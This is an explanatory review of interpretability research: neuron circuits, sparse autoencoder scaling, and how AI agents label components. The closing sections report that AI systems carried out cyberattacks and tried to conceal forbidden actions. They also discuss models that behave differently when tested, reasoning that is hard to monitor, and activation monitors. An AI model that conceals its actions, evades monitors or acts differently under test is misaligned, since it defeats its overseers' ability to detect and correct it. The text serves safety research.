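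The completeness score uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units held at their averages and the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit is held at its average. If the difference is 3.8 with only the circuit running and 0.4 with only the rest of the model running, the circuit scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.10 for completeness.

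The circuits measured before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those measured after it. Dictionary features still did somewhat better until the researchers also changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the opposite sentence (for example, singular instead of plural) to its value on the original, and averages the gradient over those steps. This took ten backward passes, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. The replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. It computes the gradient treating the normalisation factors and attention patterns as constants, then multiplies it by the change in the unit's activation.

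RelP also has a rule for Llama's gated neurons. Such a neuron has two reading directions, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Suppose the two factors are 2 and 3, so the activation is 6. An ordinary gradient credits each factor with the full 6, which makes 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient through the multiplication, so each factor gets 3 and the total equals the activation.

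With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and dictionary features needed about as many. Each of the 200 is a neuron at one token position, and the model has about 459,000 neurons at each position. Neurons also did well when the ranking used only the original sentences, without their singular or plural counterparts, which matters because nobody can write matched pairs for most behaviours. The dictionaries came from one public collection, Llama Scope, so a better dictionary might still beat the neurons.

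The completeness score rules out circuits whose neurons the full model doesn't depend on, because removing those neurons would leave the behaviour intact. But the attention heads keep working normally in both tests, so the 200 neurons don't explain how information about "secretaries" reaches the position of the verb. A list of neurons also doesn't show how they interact. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness score above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

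They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the model. After they excluded 12 neurons by hand, their method found 257 important ones. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron for state capitals changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

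Two different models, studied in different units, gave impressively similar diagrams, but the neuron descriptions are looser than the group names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as promoting words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were also the ones that made the most sense, so they are weak evidence about the other 234.

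### Rereading the image networks

Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can form sparse circuits, which supports premise 1. Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons also have an understandable function, and begins with the image network that had led researchers to believe otherwise.

Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If he is right, the circuit is not evidence that the network stores "car" this way. He knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread over unrelated neurons and then recovered by later ones.

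He has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. If so, other V-shaped objects should activate it, and pictures of cats and cars without the shape should not. The explanation would also have to cover cat legs, which were part of the original description.

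The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger problem, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were. He retrained the network with now-standard design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

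The toy model of superposition behaved differently. When it had too few dimensions, it dropped features or made them overlap. But its features were independent of one another, so it could not merge related ones into a broader category. Real images fall into many such categories, and a network that can merge two kinds of car into "car" has less need to merge a car with a dog.

Other work on image networks is less favourable to neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that filled gaps among those known from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable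 explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could attribute the AlexNet result to its old architecture, but he blames architecture mainly for problems in late layers, so the early-layer curve detectors are harder to explain that way. A curve between two neurons' preferred angles may activate both, in which case the information would lie in a combination of closely related neurons.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

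Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were a random mix.

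Researchers can test this against superposition by tracking the order in which a neuron's meanings appear during training. Under recursive generalisation, the intermediate meaning should appear before the distant one, whereas under superposition a neuron could acquire a concept unrelated to its earlier ones, as long as they rarely occur together. Cammarata says he has seen the branching pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

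Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In the formula for a gated neuron, a gate input $g \cdot h$ of 3 and a second factor $u \cdot h$ of 2 give an activation of about 5.7, and changing the second factor to −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate input is −3, the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.3 with either second factor. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, adding vectors that point in opposite directions to the stream.

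Counting the poles separately is reasonable, but the result then contradicts superposition less than it seems to. If most neurons represented one concept at each pole, and the two concepts were unrelated, the layer would represent nearly twice as many concepts as it has neurons. Superposition first appeared in the toy model in this form, with two features pointing in opposite directions. One concept per pole would rule out neurons that represent 24 concepts, but it would still allow neurons that represent two.

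Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. It depends on how deep in the network one looks, what one counts as a single thing, and above all how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and he finds that weak activations mostly add related meanings like these. Counting only strong activations in the samples he has examined most closely, he finds that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. His tool can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Because it used only the preceding text to interpret the Titanic neuron, it recorded unrelated jobs in places where the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". He says he kept a single number in the essay only because early readers felt lost without one.

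### Modes and descriptions

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested the claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Neurons in the other experts are inactive on that token.

To test how many of the selected neurons matter, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This helps efforts to describe neurons, because the strongest activations are also the easiest to describe.

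However, a model could lose many rare concepts with only a small rise in its average loss. If the loss were 2 nats per token, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058 nats. Suppose a concept matters on one token in 100,000, and losing it completely adds 5 nats to the loss on that token. The average would rise by only 0.00005 nats, so the model could lose more than 1,000 such concepts before the average rose by 2.9%. The toy model predicts that rare concepts are the most likely to share neurons, and they are also the ones this test is least able to detect.

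Tigges and colleagues then looked for a neuron's separate functions. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation on both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The neuron writes along the same direction in both modes, so later layers need other information to tell the modes apart. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

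Grouping by function is a sensible way to decide which concepts are related, since it relies on the network's connections instead of a person's intuition. But it also changes the question, because a neuron with a single mode may respond to several concepts that the network treats alike, whereas under Premise 2 each part stands for one concept.

Finally, AI research agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

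- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where it was strongly active. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
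- Agents wrote new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Testing on random text makes the 95% accuracy easier to reach, as it does for dictionary features. The description "American states" would correctly predict the Colorado neuron's behavior on most random passages and fail only on those about other states, such as Utah or Kansas. High accuracy can also make the predictions look more reliable than they would be in use. If a neuron fires on one passage in 100, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, about five out of six of the judge's predicted firings would be false alarms.

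The simulation is a better test because it measures whether the description contains the information the rest of the network uses from the neuron. However, it leaves out the weak activations, where superposition would be most likely to show. The new texts are strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but a neuron with a second, undescribed trigger could also pass this test.

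### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons through their outputs. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, however complicated the conditions that activate it. If that vector has a clear meaning, a reader knows what the neuron contributes on every input, apart from its sign and strength. An automated description of what activates the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B did not mention John.

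Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from Anthropic for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Shone and Dunlap then checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

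They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is fairly direct evidence against superposition's prediction that concepts share neurons. But the result depends on the lens. If the lens missed a neuron's second concept, the neuron would seem to contribute only one. Anthropic's researchers had reported in October 2026 that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt the average, and that an improved version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

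They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each layer could instead have recoded the stream, so that the vector for "John" in layer 10 meant something else by layer 20. Because the meanings stay nearly fixed, researchers can compare neurons in different layers directly and don't need to relabel an output vector for each layer.

Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This is a fair reading, but it means that someone who understands one neuron usually understands only a small part of how the model recalls a fact.

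In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for known tasks. They chose neurons without labelled data, by looking at the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their output vectors. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also usually do worse than trained classifiers, and they require learning a dictionary first. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, but trained methods vary a great deal, and simple prompting beat all of them in AxBench.

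### What the results depend on

The main dispute over the 90% estimate is about what counts as one job. "Do it yourself" follows from "diy", and "diy" from "iy", but someone looking for such links after the fact can connect almost any two things. The estimate should therefore be compared with the share of random directions that would pass the same judgement. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's evidence, because someone could label nearly every neuron well and still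 understand very little of what the neurons do together. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test the neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for when a model does something unexpected. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on jailbreak prompts, strings of random words, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful description should also help a person predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt alone would. For example, if a passage mentions Denver, knowing that the neuron for Colorado is active probably adds little.

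The sparsity result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons one counts. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched the shared expert that runs on every token in each layer. With the shared expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, so the code is still sparse, but less sparse than the original figure implies.

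Another problem is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens from computer code, every neuron in that expert will activate most strongly on code, even if the neuron reads a random direction. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons had unusually selective activations, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens are grouped.

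The objection has limits. The router is part of the network, so a neuron that only ever receives code is active only on code, and describing it that way is accurate. It would be a mistake, though, to credit the neuron with a distinction that the router has already made. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Routing also cannot explain the results for Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 8B, which have no router. Cammarata reports that models with and without routers look about equally clean.

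### Another set of units

These findings weaken the case for superposition among MLP neurons, but they are weaker evidence about the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression should occur in the stream and not in the neurons. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers have neurons, and it has to carry information between all of them, so compression is more useful there. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points to the parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, which found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers computed many more things than they have neurons, we would expect the decomposition to find more subcomponents.

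The toy model's pentagon is a small example of a compressed stream that feeds single-purpose neurons. If language models work this way, the features that a dictionary is trained to find in the stream are real, but the neurons in the next layer have already separated many of the same concepts. A researcher could read those concepts from the neurons without training a dictionary.

The general argument for sparse components still holds after this change, and is in some ways stronger. Premise 1 has better support, since about 200 neurons can account for verb agreement and removing most of a model's weak activations only modestly reduces its performance. Working with neurons also removes the need for most of premise 3 and makes premise 4 easier to defend, although researchers still have to show that a neuron matters for a given behaviour.

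The remaining doubts concern premise 2. The evidence suggests that neurons have one main function rather than dozens of unrelated ones, at least when they activate strongly on ordinary text. It does not show that they are disentangled in the interventional sense, which requires that changing a neuron changes only one concept. Arora and colleagues changed a capital to a state with one neuron, but Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to alter a fact. When a behaviour depends on many neurons, interpreting it means interpreting their combination, and inneratom-ai finds that larger models need more neurons for each token.

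## What grows as models grow

Premise 5 is that researchers can still find and interpret a network's components with a practical amount of resources as models grow. When Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer transformer in 2023, nobody knew whether their method would work on a commercial model, and Anthropic's interpretability team considered this a major concern.

### The dictionaries of 2024

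Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) settled part of the question. Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

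Many of the features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Another responded to misspelt variable names, division by zero and other errors in code, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

Changing the features' activations also changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. When the researchers held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. When they held the code-error feature high, it invented an error message for correct code. When they held that feature at a large negative value and gave the model faulty code, it gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Edits this strong push activations far outside their normal range, so they are better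 evidence of what a feature can do than of what it usually does.

About two weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens, for OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper focused on the practical problem that large dictionaries fill up with dead features. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the dead share rose from 2% in the smallest to 35% in the one with 4 million features and 65% in the one with 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million features therefore multiplied the live ones by only about four and a half, to roughly 12 million.

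Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially detects the same direction it writes. They also added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In the GPT-4 dictionary, only 7% of the features were dead.

Both models are now several generations old. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a similar number of features, 30 million, but these were spread over all the model's layers instead of one.

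### What a larger dictionary costs

Both teams found that a dictionary's error falls smoothly as researchers spend more on training it, which lets them predict how a larger one will do. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of variance $L$ that a fully trained dictionary leaves unexplained, given its number of features $n$ and the number $k$ active on each token:

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

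With 128 active features, this comes to about $2.14\,n^{-0.22} + 0.177$. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't depend on $n$.

The table extends the formula to sizes that nobody has trained, so its lower rows are rough estimates. The parameter counts assume a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. The compute column uses another of the paper's findings, that the number of training tokens a GPT-4 dictionary needs grows as about $n^{0.65}$. Compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, so total compute grows as about $n^{1.65}$.

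| Features | Unexplained variance | Parameters, one layer | Training compute (16 million = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 27.8% | 8 billion | 0.01 |
| 16 million | 23.2% | 131 billion | 1 |
| 1 billion | 19.9% | 8 trillion | 900 |
| 1 trillion | 18.2% | 8,000 trillion | 80 million |
| No limit | 17.7% | | |

A dictionary of 16 million features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 16 times as many parameters as the model. A dictionary of a billion features for the same layer would take up 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

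The token estimate can't hold indefinitely. If the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of features, each feature is active on fewer and fewer training examples, so Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break. They suggest dividing a dictionary among experts so that each token uses only part of it, which would reduce compute but not storage.

With the same number of active features, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

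### Rare concepts

Most concepts are rare, so a dictionary has to be very large to include them. Suppose concepts follow Zipf's law, with the $r$th most common concept having a frequency proportional to $1/r$. Suppose also that the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary correspond to the 12 million most common concepts, with 300 active at a time. The rarest concept in the dictionary would then appear about once in 700,000 tokens. To include concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, the dictionary would need about 20 billion features. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's short announcement of its GPT-4 dictionary, likewise estimates that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

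The training data would have to grow too. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used. Even representing it perfectly would barely lower the average error, so training would do little to favor including it.

Even if training did find such a feature, it would also be hard to recognise. Both teams counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens. A feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would be counted as dead 99% of the time. Some of the "dead" features may be very rare ones, although the success of the OpenAI countermeasures suggests that most were wasted.

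### The error that remains

The constant term in the formula is the more surprising obstacle. Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to level off above zero, but their formulas fitted the data much better with a constant term than without one. Raising the number of active features from 128 to 512 lowers the term only from 17.7% to 15.7%. Its exact size is uncertain, since another of their fits, of error against training compute, gives a value of 9%.

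Engels and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for the error that larger dictionaries do not remove. Part of this error may be noise that the model ignores, and a dictionary would lose nothing by leaving that part out. Gao and colleagues mention this possibility, and also the possibility that activations contain structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

When GPT-4 received the 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstruction in place of its own activations at one layer, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. What the dictionary leaves out is therefore not all noise, and includes a good deal that the model uses. The test doesn't show how much of the error a larger dictionary would remove.

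By a more common measure, the same dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure compares the rise in loss from using the dictionary with the rise from setting the activations to zero, which is so damaging that almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 nats, rises to 2.2 with the dictionary and rises to 13 with the activations at zero. The dictionary then preserves 98.2% of the difference. But if a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, using the dictionary raises the loss as much as cutting the training compute by 90%.

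*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best dictionaries of the time typically reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute. That estimate was for one dictionary at one layer. Studying circuits requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors may add up. Attribution graphs avoid that buildup only by relying on error nodes.

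### Curved features

A dictionary can also grow without covering new concepts. It represents a curve, such as the curve for the number of characters in a line, as a series of segments, and a larger dictionary can always divide the curve into shorter segments.

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has $m$ evenly spaced directions around it, with one active at a time. The average squared error is about $3.3/m^2$, which is 0.050 for 8 directions, 0.013 for 16 and 0.003 for 32. (Two neighbouring directions together could reproduce any point exactly, but that would use up an extra active feature.)

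If the model uses this circle on 10% of tokens, going from 32 directions to 64 lowers the average error by 0.00024, or about 7.5 millionths per added direction. A feature for a new concept that has strength 1 and appears once in a million tokens would lower the error by only one millionth. Training would therefore divide the circle more finely before it added the new concept.

For a single circle this competition ends fairly soon, because the benefit of another direction falls as $m^{-3}$. The circle would absorb about 900 directions before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens became equally worthwhile. A surface with more dimensions absorbs many more. With ten dimensions, the error falls only as about $m^{-0.2}$, and the same calculation gives roughly a million directions. In 2025 Michaud and colleagues raised the concern that curved features could absorb ever more of a growing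 dictionary.

How serious this is depends on how many dimensions such features have and how quickly concepts become rarer. The best-studied examples, the days of the week and the character count, are one-dimensional curves, which are the mildest case. But the problem would be easy to miss, because a larger dictionary would have more live features and a lower error, and a labeller could describe each new feature accurately ("about 40 characters into the line") even though the dictionary had learned nothing new.

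### More neurons on every token

Researchers who study neurons don't have to choose a dictionary size, but larger models have more neurons and use more of them at once.

inneratom-ai measured this in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Like Tigges and colleagues, the study silenced the weakest neurons on each token, and it found the smallest share that each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss within 2.9%.

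In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), the share of neurons needed on each token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the larger models were sparser in the sense that premise 1 requires. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, 36 times as many as the smallest, which has about 37,000. The number needed on each token therefore rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. It would have stayed at 14,000 only if the share had fallen to about 1%.

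The families cover very different ranges of size, so the last column of the table gives the rise per tenfold increase in parameters, calculated from each family's smallest and largest models.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
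| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

The number of neurons needed rises with model size in every case, but at different rates. Size isn't the only influence, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the largest OLMo model. The number also rises between two Granite mixture-of-experts models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

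For someone who wants to understand a prediction, the number of active neurons matters more than the share that are active. At one second per active neuron, a person would need about four hours to examine one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours in the largest. The number of possible pairs of active neurons rises from about 98 million to 41 billion.

Some of these neurons are probably unnecessary. A neuron can activate strongly without having much effect on the output, so ranking neurons by their effect might give much shorter lists. Explaining one behaviour can also take far fewer neurons than explaining everything the model does on a token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for verb agreement in a model with eight billion parameters. The inneratom-ai study doesn't measure whether such circuits also need more neurons in larger models.

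But the 2.9% budget is not especially strict. If cutting training compute tenfold raises the loss by 10%, as in the dictionary example, then a 2.9% rise is like losing about half the compute. A more faithful account would need more neurons.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

A longer list would be less of a problem if its entries became clearer, and Cammarata reports that in some respects they do. His image networks were readable at every size, and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars, which are easier to describe exactly than neurons for cars in general. He also reports that language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, give results similar to those for Qwen3-32B.

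This suggests that neurons do not become unreadable as models grow, but it is weaker evidence that growth makes them more readable. The neurons that scored badly in 2023 came from a one-layer model, and researchers judged them with the tools of that time. The 2026 neurons come from models with different architectures, and AI agents help to examine them. A fair test would compare models of one family at several sizes, using the same labeller and pass mark. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

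For dictionary features, the trend depends on whether the dictionary or the model is growing. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were generally better for the same language model. The larger dictionaries had features that detected more of the 61 known concepts well, and simple word patterns predicted more of the features' activity. But Gao and colleagues report that many random activations of their features, "especially in GPT-4", did not fit a single meaning.

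Labels can also seem better than they are, and this problem gets worse as features become more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on the standard simulation test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but it also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive.

Even the Golden Gate feature is less specific than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge, and Anthropic's own examples of weak activations include other San Francisco landmarks. The feature being active therefore doesn't show that the model is representing the bridge.

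### How far each method has reached

The methods have reached models of very different sizes, partly because they attempt different things.

| Unit | Largest models reached | What researchers did there |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Decomposed one layer of GPT-4 and of Claude 3 Sonnet, and traced single prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Neurons | Open models with up to trillions of parameters | Described what individual neurons do |
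| Subcomponents of the parameters | A four-layer model with 67 million parameters | Decomposed every matrix except those that convert to and from tokens |
| Single weights | Small weight-sparse models of Python code | Worked out circuits for simple tasks and described single weights |

The methods that explain most about how a model computes have been used only on the smallest models. Describing a neuron takes little more than running the model and examining one unit, even in a model with a trillion parameters. Parameter decomposition, however, has to rebuild nearly the whole network from new parts, and weight-sparse training has to train the network again with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. The neuron results come from open models, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they hold for those companies' models, whose architectures are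 secret, though they probably do in part.

### A complete list as a guarantee

Much of the interest in describing every component comes from AI safety. In its announcement, OpenAI notes that engineers can assess cars from the specifications of their parts, and hopes that interpretability will one day give similarly strong assurances about AI models. If researchers had an accurate description of every component, they could search the list for anything dangerous, such as a rule that makes a model behave differently when it detects a test. Finding nothing would give them evidence about situations nobody had tried. Behavioural tests can't provide this, because no set of tests includes every input.

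This argument needs a list of features that is complete where it matters, not just long and readable. A rule that applies only to a secret password might be active on fewer than one token in a billion, so a dictionary would probably leave it out. The omission would not noticeably affect the reconstruction error or the model's average loss, so a high overall score is very weak evidence that the list includes such rules.

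Researchers know how many neurons a model has, but in a large model even a small unexplained share can be many neurons. Cammarata cannot yet explain 2–4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. At the same rate, between 53,000 and 107,000 of the roughly 2.7 million poles in the largest Gemma 3 model would remain unexplained.

A complete list of a model's features also wouldn't show what they do together. A model could combine harmless features for a person's name, a medical condition and letter writing to reveal something private. Conversely, features that look alarming may not indicate dangerous behavior. Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into this, because a model can represent lies without telling them. Any model that can interpret news articles needs some representation of deception. A safety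 case would have to show when that representation affects the model's output, which requires studying its circuits.

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, and that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A partial list of a model's mechanisms can still be useful, because researchers can investigate a dangerous mechanism it reveals without having found the others. They need the whole list only to claim that the model contains nothing dangerous.

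### Whether AI agents remove the bottleneck

A million neurons are too many for people to describe carefully, but AI agents can do it. Tigges and colleagues used agents to experiment on neurons and describe them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. The agents group the texts that activate the neuron by meaning, write an explanation, compare it with the neuron's real activity, and revise it. In three open models, these explanations predicted activations better than explanations written in one attempt.

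The compute needed to write labels is therefore becoming manageable. If an agent used 20,000 tokens to label each component, it would need 27 billion tokens for the neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model, 320 billion for a dictionary of 16 million features, and 20 trillion for a billion features.

Checking the labels thoroughly is more expensive. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million. If its label wrongly fits one token in 1,000, there are 1,000 false matches for every correct one. To be 95% confident that the rate of false matches is below one in a million, a judge would have to read about 3 million tokens of random text without finding a false match. Doing this for 16 million features would take 48 trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues found this kind of check too expensive with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used a simple program that matches word patterns instead. Testing labels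 on carefully chosen near misses would take much less reading, but it can reveal only the mistakes that someone thought to look for.

Agents also can't fix a poor choice of units. A feature that has absorbed half of another concept is still an awkward unit even if an agent describes it perfectly, and perfect labels don't describe the part of the activation that the dictionary misses.

Finally, nobody will read a million of these descriptions, so people will ask an agent to search them and report what it finds. This could work well for specific questions, especially if the agent proposes an experiment that people can repeat. To get a general assurance that a model is safe, people would have to trust the agent's judgement about what to report, and the agent may be much like the model it is examining.

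### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

These difficulties arise while models are improving quickly, and Anthropic's interpretability team has decided not to wait for a full decomposition. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't state and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

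Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that examine activations directly could help make up for this.

Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. They can often make progress with a few well-chosen measurements, without cataloguing the whole network.

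These reasons are about urgency, and they would matter even if a full decomposition were certain to succeed eventually. But they also reflect how long it is likely to take. If researchers expected a complete account of a frontier model within a year, that account would be the best tool for both jobs. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and that it measures its progress by experiment.

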